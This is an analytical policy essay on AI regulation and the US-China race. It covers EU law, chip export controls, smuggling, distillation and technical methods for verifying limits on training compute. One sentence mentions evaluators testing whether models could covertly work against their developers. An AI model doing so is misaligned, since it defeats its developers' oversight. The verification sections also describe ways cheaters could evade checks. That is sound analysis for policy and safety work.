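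The same researchers later studied more than 36,000 programmers and found that, in the short term after the block, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The original 50% figure therefore looks like a poor estimate of what a country loses without a chatbot. Both studies also measure the effect of losing access to a product, so they don't show whether the order slowed OpenAI's research.

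Companies have also held back AI products from Europe. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple and Meta and quote a complaint about the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". But Apple blamed the EU's competition rules, not the AI Act, and brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones. Such delays postpone Europeans' access to a product. They may also give companies bargaining power, since voters notice the delays and companies can choose how much to blame on regulation.

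China offers a rare example of a rule delaying a leading company's product at home. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, waited about six months for its security assessment, according to research cited by Abiri. The process later became routine. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, within a month of the measures taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Chinese models were closing the gap with American ones during this period despite the reviews, though the reviews might have slowed their progress. Baidu could also keep improving its model while it waited.

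### Comply, evade, leave or capture

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game with repeated moves. A government first regulates conduct within its borders. Companies then comply, evade the rule through regulatory arbitrage, or leave the market. The government can tolerate evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad. Companies can also capture a government, meaning they persuade it to regulate in their interest, often in return for jobs and investment.

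A company with a digital product can easily avoid a law that depends on where work takes place. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and offered the resulting service in Europe too. Governments can close such gaps. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed a law in 2018 that applied wherever a company kept its data.

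The table applies the game to actual cases.

| Response | Earlier technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after an EU rule required them | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice |
| Evade | Google scanned books under American copyright law | Developers may train models outside Europe to avoid its copyright rules |
| Leave | Google and Meta withdrew services from China | Apple and Meta withheld AI products from Europe |
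| Capture | Ireland competed for technology companies with low taxes and light regulation | Mistral, a French developer, partly shaped the AI Act in its favour |

The game fits these cases, but it includes nearly everything a company could do, so almost any case would fit. It is more useful when it predicts which response a company will choose. The theory implies that moving a laboratory should be a poor way to avoid the AI Act, since the Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are. OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with this. Its chief executive talked about leaving Europe in 2023, but two years later the company agreed to sign the code.

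Yew and colleagues list strategies that obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company could add a token human reviewer so that its software no longer counts as an autonomous system, or present a commercial project as scientific research. They cite a precedent from the car industry, where Chrysler designed a vehicle that counted as a light truck under American environmental rules, then imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax and removed the rear seats afterwards.

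Yew and colleagues rely mostly on analogies because, as they acknowledge, there was little documented avoidance of the AI Act when they wrote. For a frontier developer, the Act's most valuable exclusion is probably the one for models not yet on the market. A company could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one. It might do so for commercial or security reasons anyway, which would make regulatory arbitrage difficult to prove.

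### Whether EU rules spread

Lancieri and colleagues expect neither a Brussels effect nor global harmonisation for AI. In their framework, the result depends on how strongly governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere. The EU's USB-C rule spread because Apple saved money by making one kind of phone and no other government cared about the old charger. Governments care a great deal about AI, so fragmentation is more likely.

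The Brussels effect may be stronger for testing and security duties than for rules about who can use a feature or what a chatbot may say. A developer trains a frontier model once, then releases it in many places. If it tests the model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU, users everywhere benefit from whatever it fixes. It also can't easily secure the model's files for Europeans alone. Rules about features and chatbot output are much easier to apply in one region, so companies don't have the same reason to export them.

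It is hard to tell how much the EU has changed developers' testing, because AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, before the AI Act's duties for frontier models applied, and some would test their models without any law. A convincing example of the Brussels effect would be a safeguard that a company had resisted, then introduced for the EU and kept worldwide. Signing the code does not show that a company has done this.

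Governments have not copied the Act wholesale either. In January 2025 the United States turned towards lighter federal rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold interpret this in a shorter article as an invitation for companies to move there. The shift supports their prediction of fragmentation. But in their longer article they also expected access to data to replace computing power as the main bottleneck, and chip shortages to be easier to solve. Anthropic's account of Chinese developers in 2026 suggests the reverse, with plenty of data and too few chips. If chips remain scarce, the countries that control them will have more influence over the race than those with the most detailed AI laws.

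### Whether race rhetoric weakens regulation

Abiri argues that the race also shapes regulation. His term "Regulation Sacrifice" refers to the belief that each month gained by moving faster helps national security more than oversight could by removing risks. If every major power acts on this belief, the result is what he calls mutually assured deregulation, which leaves them all more exposed to dangerous AI.

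American politics partly supports the claim that fear of losing the AI race weakens regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned about losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In California, according to Lancieri and colleagues, companies cited the innovation race when they pressed the governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024. He signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. Fear of losing the race may have narrowed and delayed California's rules, but it did not prevent them.

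In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected.

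Competition was part of the background to the delay. In 2024, an expert report for the Commission's president had called for changes to the AI Act and GDPR to protect Europe's position in a global AI contest. But the postponement left the rules for frontier models alone, as Lawfare points out, and the Commission gained its powers over those models nine days after the amendment was published. If the race had been the main reason for the delay, the EU would probably have relaxed those rules first. The same amendment banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment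 as a broad pause on AI regulation.

Race rhetoric can also rest on a mistaken view of how the rival regulates AI. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in January 2025 that Biden's order had held American companies back without anyone asking whether China would restrict its own. China already had binding rules for generative AI, including reviews before public release. Observers disagree about how strict those rules are in practice. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls them "quite heavy-handed", while the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage.

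### Whether deregulation delivers what it promises

As further evidence that leads disappear quickly, Abiri cites MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. This drop overstates the convergence, because a test can't show which of the best models is ahead when they all score near the top. By mid-2026, independent assessments cited by Prabhakar and colleagues still placed leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the best closed American models.

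A six-month review like Ernie Bot's could cancel most or all of a lead of that length if developers had to stop work while they waited. None of the laws in the table requires them to stop. The laws cover testing, reporting and release, and none limits how fast a developer may improve a model it hasn't released. No government has yet tried strict limits on development, so the laws in force provide no evidence on whether such limits would make a country lose its lead.

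Abiri also argues that good regulation can speed companies up. His best example is American drug approval, where the median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. The reform charged drug companies fees that paid for more reviewers, which suggests that delays depend partly on how well a government funds its regulator. By the same reasoning, the staffing of the AI Office would affect competitiveness as well as safety.

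Some of his other evidence is weaker. Companies that completed a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but stronger companies were probably more likely to finish. As early evidence about AI rules, he presents a survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted clear regulation, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also accepts that bad rules do damage. American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis cost banks more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

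Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country more vulnerable to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Supporters of racing reply that someone will build these systems anyway, and that a country is safer if it understands them before its adversaries do. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also argues that being first could bring advantages that accumulate.

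When AI capabilities spread quickly between countries, a lead is less valuable. Strict safeguards on American models are also less useful, because attackers can use a foreign model with weaker safeguards, such as DeepSeek's. Domestic rules can still prevent accidents in American laboratories and make their models harder to steal, which would slow the spread. They can make a foreign developer test its models only if it wants to sell them in the country that requires the tests.

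## Evidence from export controls

Export controls target a rival country, while most AI laws regulate a country's own companies or foreign companies that sell there. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, partly to slow Chinese developers down. These controls have been in force long enough for researchers to measure some of their effects.

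### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its first chip rules, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, then made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year.

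BIS did not close this gap until October 2023, so the controls did little to restrict training in China during their first year. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the new rules replaced the connection limit with one on performance density, and required licences for exports to more countries through which chips might reach China.

| Date | American rule | What China could buy or use |
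|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest chips, and limits on chipmaking tools | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips and tools | H20, with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Official Nvidia sales stopped |
| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted | Chinese regulators then blocked purchases themselves |
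| December 2025 | Plan to approve H200 sales | Orders were still in doubt in spring 2026 |
| May 2026 | Ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips reaffirmed | No legal purchases of Blackwell chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Small amounts of rented compute, or more with a licence |

American policy has changed direction over time. The H200 is the most powerful AI chip Washington has ever approved for China, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

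Enforcement is difficult because chips often change hands several times. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that Nvidia and server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips or deliberately ignore warning signs. BIS can fine foreign resellers, but American prosecutors can't try them until they are extradited. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the largest smuggling case. Avellar and Grunewald think this budget would still leave BIS short of resources.

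### How much compute China has

Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Their estimates for China differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, reports that since 2022 about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

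ChinaTalk includes rented chips and estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of 20 million.

| How China gets the compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
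| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The article acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Chinese companies make far fewer chips than China could use. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output that year. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. American controls also keep advanced lithography machines out of China, so Chinese factories can't match the transistor density of the best foreign chips.

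Even Huawei's output has depended on foreign parts. Its leading chip in 2025 contained processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory.

### Why the lag doesn't measure the controls

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Its models were three to eight months behind in mid-2026, according to assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 was behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026).

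If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the sevenfold American advantage in the customs data equals about 17 months of growth. The lag between models may be shorter partly because American compute is divided among several developers and their customers. Chinese developers may also get more out of each chip, or benefit from smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation.

A six-month lag doesn't show whether export controls work, because without them China might have drawn level or might have been six months behind anyway. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they would probably buy fewer chips even without the controls. If American progress accelerates, the same difference in capability also amounts to a shorter lag. Testing each country's best model reveals little about how many people its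 chips can serve.

To judge the effect of export controls, we should compare what Chinese developers achieved with what they would have achieved without controls, given the same money and talent. China spent almost $18 billion on H20 chips, which provided as much compute as about 220,000 H100s. At $25,000 per H100, a price that appears in Epoch AI's smuggling data, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. By this rough estimate, the restriction cut the compute that China got for its money by more than two thirds. The estimate overstates the damage, because the H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth and is very good at running trained models.

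Estimating how many months of delay the lost compute caused is much harder. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Researchers could look for more such cases by comparing Chinese developers that had good access to Nvidia chips with similarly funded ones that didn't. The H20 ban of April 2025 might have been a useful natural experiment, but Washington lifted it within months, and Beijing then stopped the purchases itself.

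### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts from public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. The researchers reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Their central guess is that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

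Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with diverting servers made by Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. The accused are Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that from 2024 they arranged the sale of $2.5 billion in servers to a company in Southeast Asia, knowing that the servers would go on to China. The indictment describes dummy servers that stood in for the real ones during audits (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed people using hair dryers to remove and replace labels.

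*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the allegations against him. Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the investigation. Nvidia says strict compliance is a top priority. Prosecutors explicitly state in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but they appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

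About a fifth of the shipments by value came in the few weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May 2025. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, Liaw allegedly wrote, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" If the allegation is true, announcing the rule four months in advance gave smugglers time to rush shipments before it took effect.

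The evidence in the other large case is weaker. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may never have reached China. US officials disagreed about how to respond. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that the Treasury and other agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers, while a senator demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning.

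### Renting compute abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on Nvidia chips without importing any by renting access to chips in Malaysia or Thailand. For years this was generally legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. Renting is the largest and most uncertain item in ChinaTalk's estimate.

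On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. He published no evidence. The Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot did not respond.

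Even if Moonshot used the chips, renting them may have been legal. Under the rules at the time, the supplier needed a licence if a Chinese company was buying the chips or would remotely use more than half of the data centre's compute. The law was much less settled for smaller tenants. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot both acquired servers and used chips remotely. The acquisition would be easier to prove unlawful.

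The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with exceptions for American companies.

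The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. The rule is also too new for anyone to measure its effect on Chinese developers.

### Distillation

Chip controls do not stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that OpenAI has made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls. The Chinese government rejects the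 accusations.

Distillation is common and often legitimate, so the dispute is about permission and scale. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) notes that a compromise would require the US and China to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather evidence of it.

Distillation also makes the lag between models harder to interpret. In an April 2026 cable, the US State Department claimed that distilled models can match the originals on selected tests without having their full abilities. If so, the true gap is wider than the published one. The department sent the cable to rally other governments against Chinese companies, so the claim needs independent testing. In Gan's simulations, even halving everything a follower learns from the leader added less than three months to its catch-up time.

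### Suspending foreign access to models

In June 2026 the US government, citing security concerns, abruptly suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Restricting access to models can work much faster than restricting chip exports, because a developer can close an account in minutes, while chips already exported remain useful for years.

But the developer has to know who its users are. Anthropic says the 24,000 fake accounts got through even though it already refused service to users in China. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after the suspension. If Moonshot did copy Fable, either it had finished copying before the suspension or the suspension failed to stop it.

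A ban on all foreigners also affects allies and ordinary customers. A German company that loses access to an American model overnight has a reason to switch to an open-weight Chinese one, which no government can take back once it is downloaded. This could weaken American firms without slowing Chinese ones. BIS moved in the opposite direction in November. Its remote-access rule rescinded the Biden administration's unenforced control on exporting model weights, the files that contain a trained model (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

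### Time for safety, self-sufficiency and cooperation

Supporters say the controls give the United States time to make AI safe before China catches up. The evidence on chips supports part of this argument, since China has much less compute than it could otherwise have bought. But extra time makes AI safer only if developers use it for safety, and the controls don't require them to. Anthropic's Amodei links the controls to safety, calling for both tighter controls and a slower pace in the same essay. President Trump rejected the essay's call for new guardrails and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government with that view may use the extra time to extend its lead.

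Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. It forecasts that China will stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Revenue is a poor measure of technical progress, because it can grow quickly from a small base while the chips remain far behind.

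Export controls on chips can help China become self-sufficient by giving Huawei customers who can't buy from Nvidia, but controls on chipmaking tools make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that selling China more chips would barely hurt Huawei, because Beijing creates demand for domestic chips anyway. Beijing blocked purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington allowed them, which supports this argument. China might have started its push for self-sufficiency without the controls, although they probably made it more urgent.

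It is harder to judge how much the controls have damaged cooperation. China responded to American restrictions by cutting off exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considered sanctions over the Moonshot accusations, and *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports rising tension between the two governments. Yet two months later Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The controls did not prevent the talks, but they may make it harder to reach an agreement that requires trust.

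The United States could also offer to relax the controls as part of a deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had to resume sales to China to get rare-earth shipments moving again. In principle, the United States could instead trade chips for inspections of Chinese data centres. But each concession it makes for minerals leaves it less to offer for inspections, and China may not value permission to buy chips that it has told its own companies to avoid.

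## Technical evidence on monitoring AI development

Before offering China chips in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centres, the United States would need to know what the inspectors could find out. Engineers have proposed dozens of ways to monitor AI development and tested a few, but nobody has yet used any of them to verify an AI agreement between rival countries. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 have no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

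### From a promise to checkable claims

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe.

Suppose the two countries set the limit at 10²⁵ operations, the figure above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Inspectors can't watch the operations add up from outside, but they can work out how many chips it would take to break the limit. An Nvidia H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. With 10,000 H100s, a forbidden run would take

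10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 1,000 chips it would take more than nine months.

To judge whether both countries are keeping the promise, inspectors need to establish that declared chips are where their owners say they are, that those chips do only the declared work, and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem in a similar way and compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements. It finds that the proposals focus mainly on controlling chips that inspectors already know about, and less on newly made or hidden ones. This is a serious weakness, because a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it somewhere inspectors had never visited.

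### People, proofs and equipment

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also start by turning broad goals into checkable claims. They then distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary.

Oversight depends on people who have access to a developer's work. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, testing whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its reports. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements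 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

People inside a company can notice things that nobody thought to measure. But a rival government would be unlikely to rely on assessors the company chose, and an American company would be very reluctant to give Chinese inspectors its source code.

A proof-based check could reveal much less. As Lawfare explains, one side can run agreed code on its private data and let the other confirm that the right code ran on the right data, while showing it only the result. A simpler check is to rerun a sample of the declared work on the verifier's machines and compare the outputs. But chips can round numbers differently, so two honest runs may not match, and a cheater could blame a real discrepancy on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance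 Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding, so an honest run should match exactly, at least for inference (running a model that has already been trained).

Infrastructure-based verification uses equipment in or around the chips, such as a device that records what enters and leaves a data centre. It can supply evidence for the other two approaches, since an inspector needs a reliable record of the work to repeat a sample of it.

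### Where the declared chips are

To check whether a chip is missing, an inspector needs a list of the chips that should be there. The United States has no complete list. BIS has records of licences and shipments, but these show how many chips a customer has received over time, not which chips are in a given building today. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. To cover resold chips, the registry would need help from foreign resellers and governments, and some may refuse.

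Their ratings below cover methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. "Novel" means nobody currently uses the method to verify export controls, although it could work with existing technology or legal powers.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
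| Remote inspections with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, only during setup |
| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Audits of compute supplied by cloud providers | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

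On-site inspectors compare a sample of serial numbers with the list. This can fail if they trust labels too much, as with the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors say one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking visitors' and guides' credentials, confirming that the equipment works, and ideally verifying a running chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key. They would reserve these visits for risky exports because of the cost.

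A cheaper method is to pick a chip at random and ask its owner to send it to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This need not disrupt the data centre much. In a study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, engineers were already replacing about 0.45% a year.

A few requests can reveal a large diversion of chips. More than a third of the chips Megaspeed imported could not be accounted for by Nvidia, so requests to five chips chosen at random would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. A failed request would justify an investigation but would not prove smuggling.

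### Locating a chip by the speed of light

Delay-based checks avoid moving the chip. A landmark server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which uses its own secret key to reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms going each way, so the chip is within

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km of the server.

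Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is probably much closer to the server than the maximum distance its reply time allows. A fast reply can show that a chip is near the server, but a slow one can't show that it is far away, because the network may be slow.

Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on the landmark server's location. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's large southern island, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Singapore would rule out Hainan. The Chinese border is only about 800 km from Bangkok, so a server there would need a reply within 8 ms to exclude China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest building dense networks of landmark servers near high-risk countries.

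Engineers have built a basic prototype of location verification for H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing a version for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. These costs are tiny compared with the value of the chips. In March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification on exported AI chips.

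The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it can't detect diversion during shipping. Owners might also interfere with the timing, or an attacker might compromise a landmark server. Combining the checks with a registry and occasional inspections would make cheating harder.

The gap in coverage is more serious for an agreement with China, because Nvidia's software wouldn't locate chips from Chinese companies, which ChinaTalk estimates supply about a third of the compute that China can use. Beijing would also have little reason to trust a system run by an American company. Each country would probably need its own landmark servers, or servers that both could check, and Chinese chipmakers would have to build the same features into their chips.

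### What cloud providers can already see

Confirming that a chip is where its owner declared it does not show whether it is training a forbidden model. For rented chips, the provider's billing records are the obvious place to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now because providers already record the type of chip, the hours used, the power consumed and the network traffic.

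In the earlier example, a forbidden run takes about 7 million H100-hours. A provider could alert an auditor when a customer reached some fraction of that, without reading the customer's code or data. The same records would help enforce the November 2026 US rule on renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. But one provider can't see what a customer rents elsewhere, and its records don't cover companies that own their data centres.

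Software can also classify workloads from their use of power, memory and networks. In one study that Ansari cites, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs could be false alarms if training runs are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software was right 95% of the time for both training and other work, it would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them wrongly. Auditors could use the results to choose which jobs to examine, but not as evidence of a violation. The study also used cooperative conditions, and researchers haven't systematically tested the software against someone trying to disguise the work.

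Electricity meters are even less specific. They can show that a data centre is busy, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway for the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. The gateway computes hashes of all the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if someone alters the data but don't reveal it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic itself.

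Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the work and checks whether the results match what the operator declared. The inspectors learn whether the operator passed, but they don't see the data. This could reduce the danger, described in the models of transparency, that two near-equal rivals learn exactly how close they are.

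Sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the total is. If only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance. The method is therefore much better at catching regular misreporting than a single small violation.

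Neither country would want to trust the other's processors to compute the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that no single technique for detecting hidden tampering in chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their gateway avoids the problem by using passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that both sides receive the same signal and can check the results on their own equipment. Where the gateway needs random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly, so neither can choose them.

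The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They intend the system to work for clusters of 100,000 chips or more, but nobody has shown that it does. The operator would have to store an enormous amount of traffic for as long as the agreement required.

The gateway is supposed to stop the results of secret work from leaving the cluster through the cables. Even a perfect gateway would not stop the work itself, and inspectors would still have to watch the building for anything that left another way.

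### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites can detect large data centres well, mainly by the centres' cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size could complete the prohibited training run in a month. A site a tenth as large could complete it in under ten months and might go undetected by satellite the whole time.

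The problem gets worse if the agreement sets a lower limit. 1,000 H100s would reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Governments might have to lower the limit repeatedly, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the limit falls, efforts to detect hidden sites fail before efforts to control known chips or track new ones.

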